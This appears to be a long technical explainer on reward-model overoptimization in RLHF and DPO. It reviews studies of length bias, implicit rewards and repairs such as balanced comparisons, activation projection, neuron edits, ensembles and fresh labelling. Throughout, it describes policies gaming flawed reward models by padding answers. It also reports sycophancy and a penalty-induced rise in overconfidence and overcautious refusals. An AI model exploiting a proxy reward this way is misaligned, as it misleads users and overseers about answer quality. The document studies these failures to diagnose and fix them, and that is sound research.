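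Changing one component at a time can't always isolate a single cause, because a fault may depend on two components together. Strong optimization against a reward model that favours length produces long answers. Either weaker optimization or a corrected reward model would prevent this, so changing just one of them would make it look like the only cause. A change can also have side effects. For example, a length penalty can increase overconfidence, which a test that measures only length would miss.

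### How much of the gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues applied this method to length in 2023. They used PPO to train policies based on Llama-7B on three sets of comparisons, WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. In Stack, upvotes on a technical forum decided which answer counted as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair and was told to be unhelpful in the one that would count as worse. Answers more than doubled in length on WebGPT, and grew from 203 to 257 tokens on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

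When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, 27 percent of the gain in reward remained on RLCD, 2 percent on WebGPT and 53 percent on Stack. This calculation attributes to length everything that comes with a longer answer, including useful detail, so the share of the gain that disappeared is an upper limit on the share that came from padding.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that measures only how close an answer is to a target length L:

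reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The target was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, all running on OpenAI models, compared the new answers with those of the policy before PPO. The table shows how often the panel preferred the new answers and how long those answers were on average, in tokens.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
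| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A formula with no information about quality did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. On WebGPT, answers under the formula were about half as long as those under the learned reward, so most of the extra length brought almost no benefit the panel could detect.

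Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may favour long answers, which would inflate the first two rows. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than training with the formula did, and the panel liked it less. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. Win rates on these two datasets were lower without the penalty, which fits this idea.

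### Changes to the policy's training and to the reward model

Singhal and colleagues next tried to stop answers from growing longer. They first changed the PPO stage by tripling the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards, leaving out long answers, or subtracting a penalty for length. They then changed the reward model's training data. They removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often, or added pairs in which an answer to the prompt beat an answer to some other prompt. They also trained on about half of the comparisons, selected by how confidently an earlier reward model had predicted them.

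The next table gives the average length of each run's answers and how often the panel preferred them to answers from standard PPO. A dash means that the reward failed to rise or that there is no published result.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| PPO: stronger KL penalty | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| PPO: rescaled rewards | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
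| PPO: long answers left out | 127 (48%) | – | – |
| PPO: length penalty | – | – | 72 (44%) |
| Reward model: balanced lengths | – | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| Reward model: mismatched pairs added | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |
| Reward model: selected comparisons | 141 (44%) | 244 (44%) | 97 (50%) |

The changes to PPO often limited the growth, but answers still ended up longer than before training in every successful run. Length also remained the main source of the gain in reward. With the stronger KL penalty on WebGPT, the policy changed less, but still mainly toward longer answers. Answers grew by only 20 tokens, and the shift to longer answers accounted for 85 percent of the much smaller gain in reward.

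Balancing the Stack comparisons was the clearest success. The correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens, below the 203 before training, and the panel preferred them to the standard answers 57 percent of the time. A panel biased towards length would be less likely to prefer these shorter answers, so the bias strengthens the evidence here.

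Balancing worked less well on two other datasets. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation with length but left the reward model with an accuracy of 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, although longer answers no longer won more often.

To explain this persistence, the researchers trained reward models for several passes over the data and tracked the predicted score difference for each comparison. Most differences stayed near zero, so the models were learning little from most pairs. Their confident predictions, right or wrong, usually favoured the longer answer. Always picking the longer answer matches the WebGPT labels 55.7 percent of the time, and the standard reward model matched them only 61.5 percent of the time.

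### Why Singhal and colleagues blame the reward model

Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models are the main source of the bias toward length, because reward correlates strongly with length and changes to the PPO stage didn't reduce length's share of the gain in reward. In a further experiment, which they report only briefly, they trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, for which a short refusal often wins. Its scores correlated negatively with length (about −0.3), and PPO with this reward model didn't lengthen the answers. This supports their conclusion by showing that PPO doesn't make answers longer regardless of the reward.

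The comparison between the two groups of changes is less fair than it looks. A stronger KL penalty leaves the reward unchanged, so it was unlikely to make the policy optimize for something else. A length penalty does change the reward, although the researchers count it as a change to PPO. All three changes to the reward model were changes to its training data. The success on Stack therefore shows that the comparisons and the reward model matter together, but it doesn't show how much of the fault came from a bias in the comparisons and how much from the network's tendency to exaggerate that bias.

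Later work supports the idea that training makes answers longer or shorter depending on which the reward favours, but current reward models don't all favour longer answers. Most of those in *One Bias After Another* penalized padding in mathematical solutions. Training against a current reward model can still make answers much longer, as it did in the 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues.

Answers can also grow longer without a reward model trained on preferences. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a verifier checked answers against a list of criteria. Criteria that required an answer to include something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and longer answers to the same prompt tended to meet more of them. Criteria that required an answer to leave something out showed no such pattern. A policy could therefore raise its score by writing more, even if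 the verifier was not biased toward length and applied each criterion correctly.

### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and DPO

Another way to vary the pipeline is to keep the comparisons and change how they affect the answers. The table compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What learns from the comparisons | What produces the answer after release | Effect of correcting the reward model |
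|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | The reward model | An unchanged policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one | Immediate |
| Reinforcement learning | The reward model, which then supplies the rewards for training the policy | Usually the trained policy alone | None until developers retrain the policy |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | The policy | The trained policy alone | There is no separate reward model to correct |

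The fault is easiest to locate with best-of-n, because developers can switch off the selection and look at the policy's ordinary answers. In the earlier example with four possible answers, heavy selection by the reward model made nearly every answer wrong, although the policy had learned nothing wrong. Gao and colleagues observed this kind of overoptimization in real language models with best-of-n, so a deployed system can fail even if its policy doesn't have a wrong goal.

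Even here, the result depends on the amount of selection as well as the reward model. With the same scoring error, picking the best of only three answers made the system more accurate.

After reinforcement learning, by contrast, the habit is in the policy's parameters. Testing the reward model shows what training favoured, but the policy may have learned something slightly different, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the wall its critic valued. Developers therefore have to test the policy as well.

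### The reward model inside a DPO policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. They start from the exact solution to the KL-penalized problem, π*. Rearranging it, as in the earlier proof, makes an answer's score equal to β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus β · log Z(x), a term that depends on the prompt x but not on the answer y. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so this term cancels:

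P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β · log(π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β · log(π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)))

This formula contains only the two policies. DPO replaces π* with π, the policy in training, and adjusts π until the formula predicts people's choices as well as possible. The loss is the same as for an ordinary reward model, except that the score is β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which is called the policy's implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely.

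Dropping the term that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function equals some policy's implicit reward plus a term of this kind.

Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The size of the step is proportional to the probability the formula currently gives to the wrong choice, as in reward model training.

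A two-point lead corresponds to an 88 percent chance of being preferred. With β = 0.1, reaching that lead requires the chosen answer's probability to rise by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, if the rejected answer's probability stays the same. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the rise per token is much smaller. It averages about 11 percent for a 200-token answer and about 49 percent for a 50-token answer.

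### Length growth under DPO

Policies trained with DPO also become wordy. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen answers in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens against 76 for dialogues and 38 against 35 for summaries. The DPO policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

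Singhal and colleagues found that answers also grew longer with DPO on all three of their datasets, though less than with PPO. DPO answers averaged 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD. They didn't match the two methods for KL divergence, so DPO may have produced shorter answers only because it moved the policy less.

Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of its variance on the policy's own answers. They conclude that the implicit reward model fails out of distribution, as an ordinary reward model can.

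Part of this correlation may arise because longer answers sum over more tokens. Averaged over a policy's own answers, log(π/π_ref) is the KL divergence, which is never negative, and each token's average contribution is never negative either. If each token adds 0.1 on average, a 100-token answer totals 10 and a 200-token answer totals 20, even if the policy has learned nothing about length. This doesn't apply to answers that other writers produced, so the contrast between the two measurements is weaker evidence of a learned preference than it seems, though the doubling of the answers' length is unaffected.

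#### Whether the loss itself favours length

Some researchers suspect the DPO loss itself because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that a long chosen answer can build up a large implicit reward from many small changes, while a short one can't, so the loss would respond too strongly to pairs in which the longer answer won. Their alternative calculates the implicit reward from the same number of tokens in each answer, sampling at random from the longer one. It reduced verbosity and improved on DPO by 5 to 12 percent.

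*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) instead reduces the weight of the extra tokens in the longer answer. Across three families of models, this method produced answers that were 10 to 40 percent shorter than DPO's and did better on benchmarks. More capable models were less sensitive to length in the first place.

The theoretical arguments are less convincing than these results. Liu and colleagues calculate that the loss is more sensitive to the probability of the less probable answer, which is usually the longer one. But training changes the model's parameters through a gradient that depends on log-probabilities, and the loss is equally sensitive to both answers' log-probabilities. Lu and colleagues' argument must also be weighed against an opposing effect, because the gradient gives less weight to pairs with a larger lead. A pair whose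 long chosen answer leads by two points gets a weight of 0.12, while a pair with a half-point lead gets 0.38. The net effect depends on the model and the data.

The experiments also leave the cause partly uncertain. Changing the loss while keeping the same comparisons made the answers shorter, so the loss affects length. But a loss that gives extra tokens less weight would shorten answers even if all the bias came from the comparisons.

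### Overoptimization under DPO

DPO has no separate reward score to watch for overoptimization, so researchers look at how quality changes with KL divergence instead. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same difference in implicit rewards. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

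With all three methods, performance peaked and then declined as the divergence grew. Under weak KL constraints, most runs of the largest model performed best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse with further training. IPO was less prone to this than the other two.

The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fit these results well. However, a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fit them about as well, so the formula's fit doesn't establish that the two kinds of training fail for the same reason.

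Length was only part of the problem. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the DPO loss, quality still peaked and then declined, and the correction may have made the decline worse.

Their explanation is that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 40 percent each and C 20 percent. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and no comparison includes C. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal implicit rewards. A policy that gives A and B 50 percent each achieves this, but so does one that gives them 5 percent each and C 90 percent.

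An ordinary reward model would also give C an arbitrary score. But in reinforcement learning the policy would sometimes write C, and the KL penalty would then discourage making it too common. DPO never samples C during training, and its loss doesn't depend directly on C's probability. In a toy version with a small network and a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data and made the sequences in the comparison less likely.

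### What failure without a reward model implies

These experiments show that overoptimization and increasingly long answers can occur without a separate reward model, though reward models may still contribute to both problems in RLHF. DPO trains the policy itself to infer what people prefer, using the same kind of comparisons and the same loss as a reward model, so the policy can acquire the errors that a reward model would have acquired.

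DPO also does not show that the policy is at fault independently of its reward. After reinforcement learning, researchers can compare the policy's behavior with the scores of the reward model that trained it and look for a mismatch. With DPO, they calculate the implicit reward from the policy itself, so the policy is by definition optimal for that reward and no such mismatch can occur.

The effect of model size is ambiguous for the same reason. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models reduced overoptimization, while a larger policy made little difference. Under DPO, the smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately and the largest was less prone to it. A larger DPO policy is also a larger implicit reward model, so the improvement may come from the larger reward model, and the two findings may not conflict.

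### Whether implicit rewards generalize worse

Explicit and implicit reward models can learn from the same data with the same loss, so researchers can change only how the network produces the score. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The two did equally well on data like the training set, but on other datasets the explicit model was more accurate in over 90 percent of the experiments. The implicit model's accuracy was 3 percent lower on average and 7 percent lower at worst.

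Lin and colleagues also tested how this difference affects a policy. They trained a small model with DPO, had it write new answers, used one of the two reward models to label which were better, and repeated the training. After two rounds, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9 percent with the explicit reward model's labels and 11.1 percent with the implicit one's. Both runs started from the same policy, so the difference must come from the better labels, apart from random variation between runs.

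The disadvantage depends on how the new data differ from the training data. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat comparisons, using six models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
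| New chat comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Razin and colleagues explain the first two rows by how each score depends on the text. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of the answer, which is similar for sentences with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the particular tokens, so training that raises it for one wording may lower it for another. In a simple test, they trained both kinds of model to prefer a few phrases of agreement to phrases of disagreement. Both learned these preferences perfectly, but on paraphrases the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones about 2 percent of the time. Razin and colleagues leave open why the implicit models did better on mathematics and code.

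They also tested whether implicit reward models do worse because the same model must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. The task was to recognize a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to its start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model picked the valid route in 99.3 percent of new pairs, slightly more than the explicit one. The same model didn't produce a single valid route when used as a policy.

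A network's accuracy as an implicit reward model can therefore differ sharply from its performance as a policy. In the summarization experiments, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO models of the same size and likewise found no clear relationship between how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs of summaries and how good the policy's own summaries were.

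## Repairing the reward model, and why biases shift

Developers who find that a reward model overrates long answers can change its training comparisons, its network or its scores, or collect new labels. Most published repairs target one named feature. They usually reduce the reward model's reliance on that feature, but they can also discard useful information or push the policy towards another bias.

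### Changing the comparisons

Singhal and colleagues balanced the comparisons so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, and this worked well on one of the three datasets they tried. In a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues summarize, balancing lowered a reward model's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. The policy trained against that reward model averaged 125 tokens per answer, down from 198 before training. An AI judge rated this policy worse than the ordinary one in 45 percent of comparisons and better in 25 percent.

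Balancing also more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts where annotators had favoured the longer answer. Longer answers often win because they contain something the shorter ones lack. If developers discard pairs in which the longer answer won until length brings no advantage, the reward model may learn a length penalty that cancels the credit it gives for the extra content.

Developers can instead add counterfactual pairs, whose answers differ in either quality or the proxy, but not both. A 2025 method called RRM adds pairs in which the losing answer was written for a different prompt. That answer can be as long and polished as the winner, so style no longer predicts which answer wins. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, this raised the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5 to 52.5 percent and made its answers shorter. They also report that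 the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent.

RRM can't be expected to remove a bias that depends on the prompt, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user. An answer to someone else's question rarely endorses this user's mistaken belief, so agreement with the user would still help to predict the winner. More generally, counterfactual pairs correct a bias only if their makers thought to vary the feature behind it.

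### Giving length a separate output

ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Both learn from the same comparisons, but training pushes the length output to correlate with length and the quality output to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the length output and train the policy on the quality output.

This reduced the quality output's correlation with length to nearly zero, and policies trained on it did better than ordinary ones at the same answer length. Two later attempts to reproduce the benefit failed, according to Lamparth and colleagues, though one compared answers of different lengths and the other may have been a failed training run. Bu and colleagues got better results by adding the length output back with a weight that depends on the prompt, because some questions need long answers. An AI judge rated the resulting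 policy better than the ordinary one in 37 percent of comparisons and worse in 28 percent, and its answers were shorter.

Yang and colleagues try to repair the reward model without naming the bias in advance. They split its internal representation into two parts and calculate the score from only one. A second network is trained to predict people's choices from the other part, and training alters that part until the prediction fails. A third network has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, which makes the model less likely to discard information. The method made reward models less sensitive to length and sycophancy and improved the policies trained against them.

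However, this training separates the two parts by how well they predict the labels. If annotators favour flattery, or if length always accompanies quality in the data, the proxy also predicts the labels and can end up in the part that sets the score. Ng and colleagues prove that a model can recover the features that are statistically independent of a named bias such as length. Using only those features excludes the proxy, but also any part of quality that varies with length, such as thoroughness.

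### Removing a direction from the activations

*One Bias After Another* presents a repair that needs no retraining. It takes the reward model's final internal representation of an answer, a list of numbers h, and finds a direction p in which padded and concise answers differ:

p = average h of padded answers − average h of concise answers, scaled to length 1

The padded and concise answers in this calculation are correct solutions to the same problems. The repair then subtracts the part of h that lies along p:

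h_new = h − α · (p · h) · p

The term p · h measures how far the representation points in the padded direction, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 1, the new representation has no component in that direction. To remove several biases, the researchers make the bias directions perpendicular to one another and subtract the component along each in turn. Because the final layer is linear, with weights w, the score changes by −α · (p · h) · (w · p). The correction therefore raises the scores of padded answers if the reward model had penalized padding and lowers them if it had rewarded padding.

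The projection narrowed the accuracy gap between padded and concise solutions in both older and newer reward models. It also worked on hedging, since every repaired model preferred plain answers on questions it had ranked correctly and hedged answers on those it had ranked incorrectly. With the length repair, average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The researchers count this as no meaningful loss, but their test allowed a drop of up to five points, about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

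The right projection strength varies between models. In the test that attaches "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to an answer, full projection raised the correlation between the favoured label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen-based Skywork model. For the Llama-based one, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because the direction also carried real information about confidence. Half strength left that model's correlation unchanged.

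The projection failed on sycophancy. It couldn't lower the reward for agreeing with wrong suggestions without also lowering the reward for agreeing with correct ones or causing other damage. The researchers conclude that agreement with the user lies along the same direction as useful signals.

#### Projection and length curves under best-of-n

A simpler repair fits a curve of score against length over many answers, then subtracts it from the scores. Lamparth and colleagues compared the two methods by having five reward models each choose the best of 64 answers. The table gives percentages. A win rate above 50 means the repaired reward model's choices beat the original's, after a correction for length.

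| Reward model | AlpacaEval win rate, projection | AlpacaEval win rate, length curve | Mathematics accuracy, no repair | Mathematics accuracy, projection | Mathematics accuracy, length curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 54.4 | 50.4 | 32.8 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.8 | 51.2 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 66.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 51.7 | 48.2 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 71.3 |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.2 | 48.7 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 67.9 |
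| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5 | 50.1 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 68.3 |

Projection did better than the curve overall, but its gain in mathematics came almost entirely from the old DeBERTa model, and it made AllenAI's model worse on AlpacaEval. The comparison isn't independent, since Fein and Lamparth led the work on projection and also wrote the paper that compares the two.

The length curve passed the test it was designed for. Across all AlpacaEval answers, it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. But among answers to the same prompt, the average rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The two figures can diverge because some prompts call for longer answers and also tend to get higher scores. A curve fitted across prompts treats this as length bias and over-penalizes long answers within a prompt. Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so the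 within-prompt correlation is the one that affects which answer it picks.

#### Editing individual neurons

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, find the neurons in a reward model whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and hold each one at its median value. This affects less than 2 percent of the model's neurons.

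They compared the neuron edit with length corrections on RM-Bench, which has an easy set where the better answer has the more attractive style and a hard set where it has the plainer one. For one reward model, a length penalty lowered accuracy on the easy set from 88.4 to 82.4 percent and raised it on the hard set from 49.8 to 59.6 percent. A length curve brought accuracy to 59.6 percent on the easy set and 80.1 percent on the hard set, which amounts to reversing the bias. The neuron edit avoided this trade-off but changed little, with 89.0 percent on the easy set and 49.0 percent on the hard set.

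The edited reward models nevertheless produced better training labels. A Llama policy trained on labels from a small edited model had a length-corrected win rate of 41.9 percent, compared with 37.5 percent with that model's labels before the edit and 40.6 percent with labels from an unedited 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model had the highest accuracy on both reward-model benchmarks, but its labels did not produce the best policy. The policy's answers stayed about as long as before the edit, so the gain didn't come from shorter answers.

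### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results, usually by taking the average or the lowest score. This can be done without anyone having to list the biases first. If one model overrates an answer by accident, the other models' scores will often correct the error.

An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. If five reward models each overrate a long answer by two points, the average and the lowest score are both two points too high. Shared errors are likely when the members learned from the same comparisons or started from the same language model. Similarly, in Ng and colleagues' theorem about annotators, irrelevant features drop out only if some annotators ignore them.

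Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues in which an AI judge preferred best-of-n answers chosen by ensembles of reward models to those chosen by single models. But the ensembles kept the errors their members shared, including a preference for longer summaries. Agreement among reward models therefore rules out an error peculiar to one of them, though the score may still be wrong because of an error they share.

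### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

A repair can work as intended on one feature and still do damage elsewhere. To show this in ordinary reinforcement learning, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters, against the Llama-based Skywork reward model. They subtracted a penalty for length from its score:

reward = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

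They trained the policy with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, with four sampled answers per prompt, at most 256 tokens per answer and a KL penalty of β = 0.02. They did four runs at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8. At λ = 8, an answer lost 8 points for every 100 tokens.

The researchers then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 open-ended factual quiz questions from TriviaQA. For each TriviaQA question, the policy gave an answer and a probability that the answer was right. The table shows averages over the four runs.

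| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
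| Correct answers abandoned when the user objected | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but at λ = 8 the policy was less accurate on open questions and more confident, and its calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was higher. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty must have caused them. The results at λ = 4 were mostly too uncertain to establish a change.

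Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution". They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedges take up tokens. The reward model already penalizes hedging, so both parts of the reward favour a confident answer. At λ = 8, the length penalty deducts 0.8 points for a ten-token hedge, on top of whatever the reward model deducts.

The experiment provides stronger evidence of the harm than of this explanation for it. Stated confidence rose by only 4 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growth in calibration error came from the drop in accuracy. A preference for sounding confident doesn't obviously make a policy get more facts wrong. The researchers did not measure whether the policy's reward came to depend more on confidence, and they tested only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The accuracy figure at λ = 8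 is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 29 to 52 percent.

Other experiments suggest that the side effect varies. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Miao and colleagues in which a policy trained with a similar penalty got worse late in training and gave overcautious refusals. In the 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues, scaling down the reward for longer answers made answers shorter without lowering benchmark scores, although those scores wouldn't necessarily show a change in confidence.

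A length penalty could also favour agreement. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post. However, sycophancy didn't change significantly in their training experiment.

### Why a fixed test set can't detect a shifted bias

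To judge a repair, developers need to know whether it improved the policy's true quality and whether it changed features it wasn't supposed to. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always determine this, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

The proof uses a simple model in which the score is a weighted sum of features, and those features are normally distributed among the reference policy's answers. Under the formula for π*, training shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the score, divided by β. Suppose β = 1 and the reward model wrongly gives one point per unit of length. A repair that removes this point changes the averages of quality and confidence, each by minus that feature's covariance with length. The table shows the effect of this repair with four reference policies.

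| Covariance of length with quality | Covariance of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Successful repair |
| −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | Better answers, but a shifted bias |
| +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | Worse answers and a shifted bias |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Length covaries negatively with confidence if hedged answers tend to be longer, and positively with quality if longer answers tend to be more thorough. Both covariances depend on the reference policy's answers, so a benchmark made of other models' answers gives the same results in all four cases. Adding more questions, even ones about confidence, doesn't help distinguish the cases as long as the answers come from other models.

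The same repaired reward model can therefore be safe for one policy and harmful for another. A list of its scoring errors doesn't fully describe what is wrong with it, because the damage depends on which answers the policy can easily produce and which features occur together in them.

Like the theorem by Fluri and colleagues on low training error, this result shows what can happen, but not how often. Fixed tests are still somewhat informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models of varying quality. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the optimized policy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

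Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on the policy's own answers can distinguish the four outcomes. Developers would optimize one policy against the original reward model and another against the repaired one, then compare their answers for true quality and for each feature of concern. The researchers recommend using best-of-n or a short training run with at least two different reference policies, and measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

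This test can rule out a shift only among the features developers measure, and it needs a good measure of quality. In the length-penalty experiment, developers who checked only answer length and MMLU would have concluded that the repair worked.

#### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it.

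In five works, true quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the projection and the length curve, the drop appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Twelve others reported better policies but didn't measure enough other features to rule out a shift in bias. The remaining thirteen didn't measure or isolate the repair's effect on policy quality. No work measured confidence in the trained policy's answers, although a length repair is likely to affect it.

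Some of these repairs may well have worked. There is evidence that the twelve with better policies helped, and the survey shows only that they could also have introduced a new bias.

### Fresh labels on the policy's own answers

Developers can repair a reward model with fresh labels without knowing what is wrong with it, which they would need to know to edit a single feature. They train the policy for a while, have annotators compare its latest answers, retrain the reward model on the new comparisons, and resume training the policy. If the policy has learned to produce an answer that the reward model overrates, that answer now appears in the data.

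In the earlier example with four answers, the long, confident, wrong answer made up 6 percent of the reference policy's output and 79 percent after strong optimization. If annotators compare random pairs from the reference policy, about 11 percent of the pairs set this answer against a different one. With pairs from the optimized policy, about 33 percent do. The difference is far greater for rare answers. An answer with a probability of one in a million would probably not appear in 10,000 pairs, but if training raised its share to half of the output, about 5,000 of the pairs would compare it with a different answer.

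Fresh labels address the mismatch between the answers the reward model learned from and those it has to score, but they don't correct the annotators' biases.

#### Evidence from repeated rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of labelling and training. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human annotators and supplied the gold reward. In each round, it labelled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions.

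The gap between the proxy score and the gold reward narrowed with each round. In the first round, the average gold reward became negative once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round's policy started again from the reference policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

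Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. This also gave the reward model more data, but the extra data can't explain the whole improvement, because reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions still did much better than in the first round. Averaging the reward models from different rounds helped little further with the small models, though ensembles did better when the reward models were larger.

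The models were small and the labels simulated, so these results, like those of Gao and colleagues, leave out errors in people's own judgements.

#### The cost of fresh labels

Repeated labelling requires annotators to work during training, and developers have to wait for them. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls this approach effective but expensive and slow.

Newer methods need fewer labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates the reward model and the policy together as labels arrive. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched conventional training on a fixed set of 200,000. The paper extrapolates to a thousandfold saving at one million labels. The method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to choose informative comparisons, so fresh answers may account for only part of the gain.

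*AERO* (2026) uses disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to decide which of the policy's latest answers need new labels from annotators. If the reward models agree, the ensemble labels the answers. These labels train the policy but never the ensemble, which would otherwise be trained on its own errors. But reward models that share an error also agree, so an answer they all overrate may never reach an annotator, even though it needs a new label.

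### Policies trained before the repair

After reinforcement learning, correcting the reward model changes the policy only if developers train it further, and even that may not be enough.

Wolf and colleagues found that policies did best when they restarted from the reference policy in every round instead of continuing from the previous round. The policies that continued overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth, even though the reward model kept receiving fresh labels. The researchers attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which probably also slowed recovery in the models that had learned to choose option A. Similarly, ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins after the reward signal that had encouraged it to do so was gone.

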